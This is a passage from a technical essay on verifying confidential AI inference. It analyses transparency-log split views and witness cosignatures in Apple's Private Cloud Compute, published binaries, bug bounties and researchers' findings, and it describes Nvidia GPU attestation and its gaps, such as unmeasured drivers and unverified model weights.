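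A more cautious operator could leave the researchers at seven entries. Their root would be out of date but correct, and the operator could blame a delay. This works until researchers ask why phones are accepting a release they cannot find, or until the operator has to publish the next ordinary release. The operator then has to disclose the harmful entry or start a second version of the log.

So detection depends on someone comparing the releases shown to phones with those shown to researchers. Dittmar and colleagues note that users can check the status of the cloud's software by reviewing the transparency data on their own devices. A suspicious owner could then search the public log for the release listed there. Suppose one owner in 10,000 does this. If the harmful release reaches 1,000 phones, the chance that at least one of those owners checks is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. If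 it reaches 100,000 phones, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. An attack on the whole population would probably be detected, but a narrow one could well go undetected. Apple's anonymous routing makes it harder to aim a narrow attack at chosen people, but it does not make a small attack easier to detect.

The owner also relies on the phone to report accurately which release it accepted, and Apple writes the phone's software. Researchers can examine that software, and to make the phone give a false report, Apple would have to build it into an operating system that it distributes very widely.

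### Outside help against a split view

One improvement that needs no other organisation is for the phone to remember the last root it accepted and require a consistency proof before accepting a new one. Apple already does something similar in iMessage Contact Key Verification, which lets people confirm that they are messaging the right person. A user's devices check consistency proofs themselves and make sure that all the devices on the account are shown the same log. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* says this can detect split views.

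It would help less in the example above, because all of a user's devices would be in the version with root *A* and would agree with one another. If the phone remembered old roots, the operator could not show it the harmful release for an afternoon and then move it back to the public log. The operator would have to keep the phone in the false version, which would give its owner more time to notice.

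Witnesses address the problem. A witness is an independent party that stores the latest root it has signed. When the operator produces a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof, checks that the log has only grown, and countersigns the root. Phones and researchers accept only countersigned roots. In the example, a witness that has signed *A* for eight entries refuses to sign *B*, because the log cannot have two different roots at the same size. The witness stores only a few dozen bytes and checks a proof of less than a kilobyte for each new root.

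Requiring every witness to sign would let a single failed server hold up new releases, so a client would normally ask for some number *k* out of *n*. An attacker needs *k* signatures on each root, or 2*k* altogether. Honest witnesses sign one root each, and dishonest ones may sign both. With *f* dishonest witnesses there are at most *n* + *f* signatures to be had, so the attack needs

*f* ≥ 2*k* − *n*

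With five witnesses and a threshold of three, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get both *A* and *B* signed. The operator shows *A* to two of the honest witnesses and *B* to the other two, and the dishonest witness signs both. A threshold of four requires three dishonest witnesses, but then two simultaneous outages stop phones from accepting a new root. A threshold of two would be useless because the operator could get both sets of signatures from honest witnesses.

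Witnesses' signatures ensure that reviewers and phones have the same list of releases. Reviewers still have to inspect the software, because witnesses do not read it and would countersign a log that contained a harmful release, provided that everyone could see it there.

Certificate Transparency, described by Laurie and colleagues, spreads trust across logs run by different organisations. According to the blogger Sachde, browsers require each certificate to have signed timestamps from two logs. Each timestamp is a promise to include the certificate within a set period, not proof that it has been included. Sachde adds that browsers do not check every promise against the log. They trust the operators to keep their promises, and requiring two timestamps means that one dishonest operator is not enough to get an unlogged certificate accepted. Sachde warns that collusion would become easier if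 the number of operators grew.

Apple sets rules for these logs because its devices depend on them. Under Apple's log programme, an outside operator must keep its log available 99 per cent of the time, add a certificate within 24 hours of promising to, and show everyone a consistent view of the Merkle tree. Under the same approach, each PCC release would be submitted to two or more logs outside Apple, and phones would require a proof from each. To hide release 8, an attacker would then need all of the required logs to show researchers a false version. PCC is stricter in one respect, because an iPhone checks a proof that a release has been logged, while a browser accepts a promise that a certificate will be.

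A provider can also have one outside organisation run its log. sysdesign-wiki, a secondary reference on system design, reports that Meta names a third-party log for Private Processing, the service that runs WhatsApp's AI features inside confidential virtual machines. The log covers the images of those machines. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) also allows outside operators in messaging, though it says the service operator usually runs all or part of the log. With an outside log, Meta could not produce a split view by itself, but the log's operator could if Meta persuaded it to or an attacker stole its signing key. The operator replaces Meta as the single point of trust, which is a gain only if its interests differ from Meta's and it would refuse to help Meta produce a split view.

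| Arrangement | Who must take part in hiding release 8 from researchers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own log | The provider | Somebody must compare the roots |
| Phones that remember old roots | The provider | Phones can stay in a false version indefinitely |
| *k* of *n* witnesses | The provider and at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses | Outages at a high threshold, collusion at a low one |
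| Several independent logs | The operators of every log that the phone requires | Promises that nobody checks, if clients accept promises |
| One third-party log | The operator of that log | Trust in a single outside company |

The witness arrangement appears to be the best fit for PCC. The log has one author and a modest number of releases, so there is little reason to build several complete copies of it. A few universities, security firms or privacy groups could countersign its roots and would need almost no resources to do so. Apple would still control its releases and when it publishes them, and would lose only the ability to show two versions of the log, which it has no legitimate reason to do.

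### Does Apple's log have outside witnesses?

The log engineers who read Apple's documents in October 2024 saw no sign that its transparency log had witness cosignatures. Soon after Apple published its research tools, kfreds welcomed them on Hacker News and added, "I hope you'll consider adding witness cosignatures on your transparency log though." Three days later, nobody from Apple had replied. The request drew little attention, and much of the thread was about whether Apple could be trusted with the hardware.

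Apple has shown no public sign of acting on it since. Its June 2026 announcement of PCC on Google's servers does not mention witnesses for the software log, or for the ledger of Google Cloud machines, which faces the same risk of a split view. The contents list that ConductAtlas recorded in July 2026 has entries for release transparency and the log's protocol, but none for witnesses or countersignatures. Their absence is weak evidence, because one of those sections could describe such an arrangement under another name. Apple also said in June that it would update the guide again later in the year.

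The omission is odd because Apple accepts outside observers in other parts of PCC. A third party monitors how servers receive their certificates, and other companies run the relay that hides users' IP addresses. In both cases Apple gave up a power that users would otherwise have had to trust it not to abuse. Unless Apple has added similar outside checks to the log without announcing them, an iPhone that verifies an inclusion proof confirms only that the release is in a log signed by the operator. Checking that everyone else sees the same log depends on people comparing what they see.

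## What researchers can check in the published software

To learn how a release treats requests, a researcher needs the software itself, because this can't be worked out from the hash in a log entry. Apple promised in June 2024 to publish the software for every production release of PCC. A researcher can hash her download and compare the result with the log to confirm that she has the software that iPhones accept.

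### What Apple publishes

Apple publishes most of this software as binaries, which contain machine instructions, without the source code. Each image includes the operating system, the applications and all other relevant executables, along with unencrypted copies of the bootloader iBoot and the Secure Enclave's operating system, sepOS. Apple had not provided unencrypted copies of these two for any earlier platform. The Secure Enclave guards the keys that decrypt requests, so an error in sepOS could undo the node's other protections.

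Apple releases source code for a smaller set of components. Besides CloudAttestation and Thimble, the October 2024 release included `splunkloggingd`, which filters the logs that may leave a node. Apple allows the code to be used only for security research and verification. The commentator Saagar Jha pointed out at the time of release that the code came under a 90-day licence and was not open source.

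| Material | What an outsider can learn from it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Image of every production release | What the node's programs do | Machine code, published up to 90 days after logging |
| Unencrypted iBoot and sepOS | How a node starts and how the Secure Enclave handles keys | Machine code |
| Source code for some components | How Apple intended those components to work | No way to confirm that it matches the image |
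| Virtual Research Environment (VRE) | How a release behaves when it runs | A virtual machine, not a real node |
| PCC Security Guide | What Apple claims, in enough detail to test | Apple's own account |

### Running a release on a Mac

Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to list the releases in the log, download one, start it in a virtual machine and send it requests. They can also modify the software or attach a debugger, which they can't do on a production node because Apple bans privileged runtime access there.

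To test whether a release keeps prompts, a researcher might send one containing an unusual phrase and then search the virtual machine's storage and outgoing logs for it. She could also check how the node responds when one of its parts behaves incorrectly. ConductAtlas's record of the guide's contents includes "shadow tunneling", a way to replace the node's applications with stand-ins that the researcher controls.

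According to Apple, the programs that run on top of the kernel in the Virtual Research Environment (VRE) are identical to those on a real node. Apple adapted the kernel and boot process to work in a virtual machine, replaced the Secure Enclave chip with a software version, and supplied demonstration models. The VRE is therefore good evidence of what the request-handling programs do. It cannot show whether a physical server resists tampering, whether Apple's load balancer spreads requests evenly, or which settings Apple's data centres use.

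Some of these limits may soon ease. For PCC on Google's servers, Apple promised in June 2026 to publish all binaries and to give researchers access to live nodes "in research mode" through its bounty programme. It plans to publish details later this year. A researcher with that access could compare a real node's attestation and settings with those in the VRE, although a node in research mode may be configured differently from one that serves users.

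### Ninety days in service before anyone reads it

iPhones accept a release as soon as Apple logs it, while the image may follow up to 90 days later, or sooner if the relevant software updates ship first. Suppose that Apple logs a release with an accidental fault on 1 March, starts using it that day, and takes the full 90 days to publish. A reviewer needs four weeks to find the fault and reports it under the bounty rules, which withhold payment from anyone who discloses a problem before Apple has fixed it. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days, so suppose it takes all of them.

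| Date | What happens | Requests sent so far by someone who sends 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Apple logs the release, and iPhones begin to accept it | 0 |
| 30 May | Apple publishes the image on the last permitted day | 1,800 |
| 27 June | The reviewer reports the fault to Apple | 2,360 |
| 25 September | Apple ships a fix, and the reviewer can publish | 4,160 |

This is close to the worst case for a fault that a reviewer finds in four weeks. Apple could publish sooner and could fix a serious fault in days. But until somebody noticed the fault, it would carry over into later releases, so replacing the release would not help by itself.

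Frequent releases make the delay matter more. If Apple logged a new release every 30 days and waited 90 days to publish each image, it would have logged three newer releases by the time an image appeared. Reviewers would always be reading software that had probably left service. A researcher who checked the log and the list of published images every day could measure how much of the allowed delay Apple uses.

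Apple may have a security reason for some delay. The PCC operating system is a hardened subset of the foundations of iOS and macOS, so one flaw can affect both servers and phones. If Apple published a repaired server image before the matching iPhone update, attackers could compare it with the previous image, find the flaw, and use it against phones that did not yet have the fix. This would explain why the deadline refers to software updates, though Apple's announcement does not say which updates count as relevant.

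That reason supports a deadline, but it does not explain why the deadline should depend on Apple's word. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), which proposes how outsiders should review such systems, suggests a method Apple could adapt. When a company logs software that independent reviewers have not yet examined, it would include a signed promise, which other software can check, that a review will follow by a stated date. Apple could likewise put a publication date in each log entry, and phones could stop accepting a release if the date passed without an image. Apple could still deploy urgent fixes immediately.

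### From source code to image

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Ordinary builds often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. The compiler may insert the build time or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer, and a different compiler version may arrange the instructions differently.

Suppose a researcher reads the source code of `splunkloggingd` and concludes that it blocks anything a user has written. She compiles it, and the hash differs from that of the program in Apple's image. The cause could be a timestamp or one extra line in Apple's private copy that lets a user's text through, and she can't tell which from the hashes. If the build were reproducible, the hashes would match, and what she learned from the source would also hold for the program on the servers.

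Reproducible builds are practical for at least some security software. According to the framework paper, the modules for Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines, are open source with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, while the published code for AMD's equivalent firmware lacks even basic documentation. A company that cannot make its builds reproducible can instead use a trusted builder, an outside service that compiles the code and signs a statement of how it did so. Google's Oak project runs one builder on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and another on Google's own cloud. Reviewers have to trust such a builder, and Apple would have to give it source code that is now private.

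The best defence of Apple's approach is that researchers can analyse the binaries directly. The servers run these binaries, so a reviewer who works from them cannot be misled by source code that doesn't match or by a compiler that has inserted code of its own. The framework paper accepts running a binary in a confined environment and studying its behaviour as a legitimate form of review, and gives PCC as its example.

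Determined experts can inspect the published binaries, but that doesn't show how many people will. Binaries usually lack the comments and most of the names that help a reader understand source code. Dittmar and colleagues found that the PCC programs on Apple's devices had no symbols, the labels that identify functions, so they had to reconstruct how the programs worked. Far more people can read source code than can reconstruct a program this way, and they can read it faster.

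Neither approach shows how Apple has configured its servers. For example, even a reproducible build would not have exposed PCC's loose token checks, because the published code contains both the signature check and the setting that can override it. Dittmar and colleagues found the loose checks only by sending altered tokens to the live service.

### What the bounty pays for

Apple announced these maximum rewards for PCC in October 2024, and Apple's list of bounty categories still gives the same amounts in October 2026:

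| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running code of the attacker's choice with any privileges, by a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Getting request data, or sensitive information about requests, outside the protected system by a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Getting such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running unattested code from a privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
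| Data disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

At launch, Apple called these rewards comparable to those for iOS. It has since doubled its top award for attacks on its devices to $2 million, twice the top award for PCC. Apple also pays bonuses for flaws in beta software and for defeating Lockdown Mode, a restrictive setting for people at high risk of attack, but neither bonus applies to PCC, so researchers who could work on either system can earn more from the iPhone.

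Under the programme's rules, a report must describe an exploitable flaw and include a reliable way to reproduce it. Apple rejects reports of theoretical problems. It also excludes third-party hardware, so a flaw in the Intel or Nvidia chips that PCC uses in Google's data centres appears to be ineligible, unless Apple's forthcoming details change this.

The bounty programme is a poor way to expose deliberate misconduct by Apple, because Apple judges the reports and pays the rewards. A researcher who found that Apple had logged a release designed to copy prompts would have to choose between a reward and immediate publication. Many would publish, for the reputation or on principle. But finding such a release could take months of unpaid work, and nobody else offers a comparable reward for it.

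### What outsiders have found

Little research on PCC has been published. Dittmar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, only Apple had previously done deep research on Apple Intelligence together with PCC. Their study is the most detailed outside study of the system in use. They traced a request by watching the programs on a Mac mini exchange data while the Notes app summarised a text.

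Some of PCC's checks worked when researchers altered the tokens stored on the Mac. PCC rejected expired One-Time Tokens and a Token Granting Token made up entirely of zeros. By overwriting one field at a time, the researchers found that the node validated two of the token's five fields.

To test the model, the researchers built a chat program that sent prompts directly to PCC, a form of access Apple does not offer to the public. The replies showed no sign of earlier conversations, which is consistent with Apple's ban on retaining requests. This is weak evidence of deletion, because a server could store every prompt and never use it in an answer. Stronger evidence would have to come from the server software, which they did not analyse.

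They also tested the model on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, between December 2025 and early March 2026. When they supplied five worked examples with each question, as Apple had in its 2024 tests, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published results. When they asked it to reason step by step, its score fell between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. They thought differences in setup were the most likely cause, but could not rule out that Apple had benchmarked a slightly different model. Testing the VRE's demonstration models could not settle this, and Apple limits queries to the live service. One Token Granting Token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could lead Apple's servers to disable a token for a month or two.

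The most serious published flaw was in the program that sets up a server node as it starts. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, described it in the company's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026). An attacker with a privileged position on the network could use the flaw to place files on the node with the highest level of access, and the files survived a restart of the node's programs. Selmanaj used them to send some of the node's logs to his own server.

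According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, a French news report, the logs showed which app had sent each request, the type of task, and the lengths of the prompt and the answer. They did not contain the text of any prompt, but an observer who knew that somebody had sent a very long document to be summarised at a particular moment might still be able to pick out the request.

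In the fields that Selmanaj could inspect, the attestations of the altered node and a clean one looked the same, so a phone that relied on attestation would have had no basis for rejecting the altered node. The flaw does not contradict Apple's statement that its attestations cover all the code on a node, because Selmanaj's files changed the configuration of a program that Apple had already approved.

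Selmanaj worked in the VRE and did not demonstrate the attack on a production server. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) notes that his published research reported no compromise of production systems. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 and paid him $150,000, the maximum award for getting sensitive information from a privileged network position. The case supports Apple's decision to publish, since Selmanaj found the flaw with the tools Apple provides. It also shows that a program that runs on every node at start-up could still contain a serious error after Apple opened the system to inspection.

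Others, including Zhou and colleagues and Trail of Bits, have covered parts of the system. Some researchers have used the VRE mainly to study other Apple products. Dittmar and colleagues mention people who used it to debug iBoot and to run a virtual iPhone. Apple also gave auditors and selected researchers early access in 2024, but the post announcing this does not include their findings. The independent audit that Apple publishes examines the controls over how servers join the fleet, not the software.

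A short list of findings could mean that the software is sound or that few people have looked closely. Selmanaj's discovery makes the second explanation more likely, though reports that Apple resolved privately would not appear on the list.

### Who should do the reviewing

The framework paper sets out three levels of scrutiny based on who reviews the software, with each level adding reviewers to the one below:

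- **Level 1:** The company's own reviewers examine the source code before release. They sign a statement that identifies the resulting binary by its hash and enter it in a log that an independent party runs.
- **Level 2:** Outside reviewers whom the company has chosen also examine the source code. They compile it themselves, confirm that the hash matches, and publish signed reviews.
- **Level 3:** The company makes the source code public, so that anyone can review it in the same way.

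PCC does not fit neatly into any of the framework's levels. Anyone can download and run its software images, which resembles Level 3, but most of its source code is private and its builds are not reproducible, so it falls short of Level 2. It does not fully meet Level 1 either, because Apple operates the log. PCC goes further than some formally reviewed systems in one respect, because an iPhone checks that a server is running published software before sending it a request. Amazon has published an outside audit of Nitro, the design behind its cloud servers, but the framework paper notes that nothing technical guarantees that the audited designs match those in use.

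The framework paper also reports a study of whether these levels affect how ordinary people feel about sharing data. The study recruited 817 people between August and November 2024 and analysed data from 758. Each participant considered six hypothetical assistant apps that handled different kinds of personal data, such as financial or medical information, with a randomly assigned level of review or none. People were least comfortable when nobody had reviewed the app. After a brief explanation, they were most comfortable with reviewers chosen by the company. After a fuller explanation, comfort rose with each level, and three-quarters of participants preferred public source code to reviewers chosen by the company.

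When the introductory video included about a minute of extra explanation, the share of participants who wrongly thought that reviewers could see or alter personal data also fell, from 18 to 6 per cent. The study measured stated comfort with fictional apps and described every reviewer as an expert. Its results can show that people value public review more when they understand it, but not that such review finds more faults.

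In the framework, reviewers sign their findings and publish them in the log, so a device or its owner can see who has examined a release. Apple's log, as Apple describes it, records which software Apple has released and has no place for anyone else's findings. An iPhone therefore treats a release that several experts have examined the same as one that nobody outside Apple has examined. Apple could add signed reviews to the log without changing which servers phones accept. Anyone could then see which releases had no reviews, and a hospital or a newspaper could wait for a review before allowing its staff to use PCC.

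## How an Nvidia GPU attests to its state

Apple designs both the chip and the software in its PCC nodes, so one attestation bundle can describe a whole node. Many other AI services run on servers that combine an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs, and the processor and each GPU sign separate reports about themselves. A relying party has to check both kinds of report and make sure they describe the same machine.

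Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300. It protects a customer's data from the machine's operator, who may control the host's operating system and be able to read traffic between the processor and the GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a GPU cannot provide this protection by itself and has to work with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both provide such machines.

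Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University first published *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* in July 2025. Nvidia leaves much of the design undocumented, so they reconstructed it by intercepting messages between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

### The key in the chip

Nvidia burns a private key, called the Device Identity Key, into each GPU during manufacture and signs a certificate for the matching public key. This private key is the GPU's root of trust, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

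The GPU signs its reports with another key, which it derives at start-up by combining a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware. In simplified form:

attestation key = KDF(chip secret, H(firmware))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns its inputs into a cryptographic key. Different firmware produces a different key, so a GPU that has loaded altered firmware cannot sign with the key that unaltered firmware would produce. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links the report to a particular chip.

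Gu and colleagues found five certificates between a report and Nvidia:

- The root certificate is Nvidia's own and starts the chain.
- The model certificate covers a type of GPU.
- The provisioner certificate covers the authority that certifies individual chips.
- The device identity certificate covers one GPU.
- The attestation certificate covers the key that signs that GPU's reports.

The GPU supplies its device identity and attestation certificates, and the Nvidia driver supplies the rest of the certificate chain. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifying software discards the one it receives and uses its own stored copy.

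According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU also uses secure boot and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. An attacker without Nvidia's signing key could still try to install an older signed version with a known flaw. Measurements guard against this by showing the relying party which version the GPU has loaded.

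### An encrypted session with the virtual machine

When the GPU starts up, the driver inside the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, each for one purpose and one direction of data transfer. For example, different keys encrypt the prompt sent to the GPU and the answer sent back.

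The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so data passes through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The virtual machine encrypts a prompt and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there. Both sides advance a counter with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host records and resends it. A firewall on the GPU prevents the host from reading the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control settings.

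Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a faster design in which the processor and GPU encrypt the link between them in hardware, without a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for Nvidia's driver version 590, Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for the faster design in February 2026.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine but leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 encrypt it. An eight-GPU H100 server therefore gives weaker protection than a B200 server, even if all its attestations are valid.

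### Checking a GPU's report

The verification follows the general pattern of a remote attestation, with Nvidia providing both the certificates and the reference values:

1. **Challenge.** The verifying software generates a nonce and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
2. **Report.** The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data that identifies the versions of its driver and its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.
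3. **Certificates and revocation.** The software follows the certificates up to its own copy of Nvidia's root. It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, then checks the report's signature and nonce.
4. **Reference values.** The software fetches two files from Nvidia, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. Nvidia calls these files Reference Integrity Manifests. The software checks the signature on each manifest and compares the measurements in the report with the values it allows.
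5. **Result.** The software issues a list of claims, and the relying party applies its own policy to them. If the result is acceptable, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, which it needs to be in before it will run any work.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines a separate claim for most of these checks, and others that show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are enabled. A relying party should read the claims individually, because a genuine GPU with current firmware may still be in a debugging state unsuitable for private data.

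Customers can run the comparison themselves or leave it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token:

| Step | With the local verifier | With Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the report from the GPU | Customer's virtual machine | Customer's virtual machine |
| Checking the report and comparing measurements | Customer's virtual machine | Nvidia's cloud |
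| Checking for revoked certificates | Nvidia's cloud | Nvidia's cloud |
| Supplying reference values | Nvidia's cloud | Nvidia's cloud |

Nvidia labels the remote option "most secure" in its guide to that workflow. A signed token helps anyone outside the machine because a tampered virtual machine could misreport the result of a local check but could not forge Nvidia's signature. The remote service is another system that has to work correctly, though the relying party already depends on Nvidia for the chip, certificates and reference values.

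The local option only partly reduces dependence on Nvidia. Its software still contacts Nvidia for manifests and revocation status, so it will not work as designed on a network with no outside connection. Nvidia also says it collects IP addresses and data that uniquely identify each GPU when it provides attestation, so it can tell which machine made the request. Apple's token system, by contrast, aims to prevent PCC from learning which user sent a request.

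Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. The result can therefore become out of date, like any other attestation. The attestation report covers some settings that can change while the GPU runs, so a relying party could detect some later changes by repeating the challenge every hour.

### What each report leaves out

Nvidia says the GPU report covers the hardware configuration, the VBIOS and other firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up and during operation, and the microcode (low-level code for the GPU's internal controllers) that the driver loads. Nvidia's list does not include the AI program, the model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the virtual machine's operating system.

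Nvidia's attestation also leaves out the driver, even though one of the manifests carries the driver's name. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module. The reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, and that attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. CENSUS, a Greek security company, tested H100s on Google Cloud and reached the same conclusion in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). It warns that a malicious driver could interfere with setting up the encrypted session. The driver also holds the session's keys, so it could leak them.

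The processor's report covers the software that starts the virtual machine. In a TDX report, one field contains a measurement of Intel's TDX module, and another contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, normally its firmware. Four extend-only runtime registers record what the machine loads afterwards. The virtual machine can also fill a 64-byte field with data it chooses, such as a nonce. CENSUS built an Ubuntu image that bundled the kernel, its start-up files and its settings, and calculated the register value the bundle should produce. When CENSUS ran the image on Google Cloud, the register matched that value. A relying party that has a copy of an image can therefore check much of what a virtual machine has booted.

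Suppose a hospital tests and approves version A of a medical model, and a contractor runs it for the hospital on a rented H100. The contractor's virtual machine boots a standard Linux image, then loads the AI program and the weights from a separate disk. The contractor later switches to version B, which is cheaper to run but which the hospital has not tested. The GPU's firmware and the boot image have not changed, so the GPU's report still matches Nvidia's manifests and the processor's report still matches the image that the hospital approved. Every check therefore succeeds even though patients are now getting answers from version B.

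The contractor can close this gap by extending the processor's measurements to cover the program and the weights:

- The boot settings include a hash of the file system that holds the AI program and the Nvidia driver. Linux has a feature called dm-verity that checks each block of a file system against such a hash as it reads the block, so a changed program or driver would not load.
- Before loading the weights, the program hashes them and extends a runtime register with the result.

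The hospital can then compare the register with the value it expects for version A. It needs only the hash of the weights, so the developer can keep the weights secret. But the register is accurate only if the program hashes the same weights that it sends to the GPU, and the hospital has to learn that from someone who has examined the program. If a program hashed version A and loaded version B, the only evidence of the mismatch would be the measurement of the program itself.

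Companies often protect the weights by encrypting them and releasing the decryption key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation. This assures the owner of the weights that only approved software can read them. It doesn't assure the hospital that the contractor is using version A, unless the hospital controls the key or the approved software can load no other version.

### Binding the two reports together

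A valid processor report and a valid GPU report could come from different machines. An attacker could run a virtual machine without confidential GPUs and send the relying party a report from a genuine H100 elsewhere. The relying party therefore needs evidence that the virtual machine it has checked is the one using the GPU.

CENSUS linked the two by hand in April 2025, because Intel's service for checking them together did not yet work on Google Cloud. The client, which is the relying party's software, went through these steps:

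1. It sent a nonce to the virtual machine, which created a new key pair and a certificate. The virtual machine put the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the 64-byte field of the processor's report.
2. It checked Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash of the certificate.
3. It opened an encrypted connection and accepted only that certificate, which showed that the other end was the virtual machine in the report.
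4. Over this connection, the virtual machine confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode, ran the GPU attestation and returned Nvidia's signed token.
5. The client checked the token against its own policy and only then uploaded the work.

In this procedure the virtual machine chose the GPU's nonce, so the client depended on the virtual machine's software to get a fresh report from the GPU attached to it. That is reasonable if the processor's report identifies software that does this. If the measurements did not cover the driver or the attestation program, a dishonest operator could replace them and return a token from another GPU without the client detecting it. Intel describes the same dependence, in which the processor's protected environment is used to establish trust in the GPU.

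The procedure would be better if the virtual machine derived the GPU's nonce from the client's, for instance by hashing the client's nonce together with the certificate. The client could then confirm for itself that the GPU signed its report after the challenge. The client would still need the processor's report to know that the GPU was in the same machine.

Vendors now offer to combine the evidence. Intel Trust Authority can appraise both reports, and Nvidia described its own service in 2026 as checking the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements before the virtual machine receives secrets such as model decryption keys. This spares customers from writing the procedure themselves, but whoever built the virtual machine still has to supply its reference value. Nvidia's *API Documentation* shows that the company names its manifests after driver versions, GPU boards and switches,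 and the company has no way of knowing which AI program a customer meant to run.

### Reference values without a public log

Nvidia does not appear to keep a public append-only log of its reference values. It describes the manifest service as a central repository of signed files. According to a page on the IETF's wiki, the service has two endpoints, which let anyone list the available manifests and retrieve them. The list can omit a manifest that it included earlier, and neither endpoint supplies an inclusion or consistency proof. None of the claims in Nvidia's documentation concerns a log. If Nvidia keeps a log internally, customers who follow the documented procedure do not consult it.

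| | PCC on Apple's own servers | Nvidia's confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes reference values | Apple | Nvidia for the GPU; the builder of the virtual machine for its image |
| Whether they are in an append-only log | Yes, run by Apple | Apparently not; Nvidia hosts signed files |
| Whether outsiders can inspect the firmware | Yes, as binaries, including the unencrypted boot code | Mostly not; much of it is closed, though the driver's kernel modules are open source |
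| Who refuses a bad machine | The user's device, before it encrypts a request | Whoever holds the data or keys, if they have set up a check |

The signature on a manifest shows that Nvidia issued it, but not whether Nvidia issued the same one to everyone. If a government compelled Nvidia to sign firmware that leaked data from one company's GPUs, Nvidia could sign a matching manifest and serve it only to that company's machines, which it can recognise by their addresses and GPU identities. The GPUs would accept the firmware and the verifier would accept the measurements. If verifiers required an inclusion proof from a public log, Nvidia would have to put the manifest's hash where others could find it.

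Outsiders could build part of this themselves. The list of manifests is public, so a university could download every manifest each day and put their hashes in its own log. Anyone who received a manifest missing from that log would have reason to investigate. But the university could not show what a suspicious manifest's firmware did, because a manifest contains hashes of the firmware, not the firmware itself.

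An iPhone automatically refuses to use a PCC node whose software isn't in the transparency log, while Nvidia supplies evidence and a verdict but leaves customers to act on them. Nvidia's documentation for protected software containers describes a verifier that evaluates the evidence before deciding whether to release a secret. A company that sets this up can keep its model off unapproved machines, but people using its chatbot may never receive an attestation.

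### What independent researchers have found

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and an H100, and examined each for leaks and tampering. In the route that carries management commands, the driver encrypted the content of each command but left most of the surrounding data readable. The host could see when the driver issued commands. It could also change the markers that show which command to read next, which might cause the GPU to repeat, skip or reorder commands.

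Gu and colleagues found smaller problems in other routes. How long a memory transfer took revealed something about its size. The host could read the commands for erasing memory that a program no longer needed, because they were signed but not encrypted. It could also tamper with the signals sent to the driver when the erasure finished. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed data.

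None of this amounts to reading a prompt or a model's weights. But the route that matters most to a user, which carries prompts, weights and the GPU programs that process them, runs through closed-source parts of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. The researchers saw CUDA collect session keys and call encryption functions, and expected it to encrypt the data, but had to rate its security as unknown.

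Gu and colleagues could not fully determine what the firewall protects. They read the GPU's entire control area four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million steps. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned a value, compared with 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields, with it on. Nvidia has not documented what those 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues asked it to. Nvidia has also described the design inconsistently, assigning attestation to one of the GPU's security processors in a company talk and to another in its patents.

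The study covered a single H100 in each virtual machine, so it did not test the encryption between Blackwell GPUs. It used drivers from 2024 and 2025, and Nvidia may have fixed some of the problems since.

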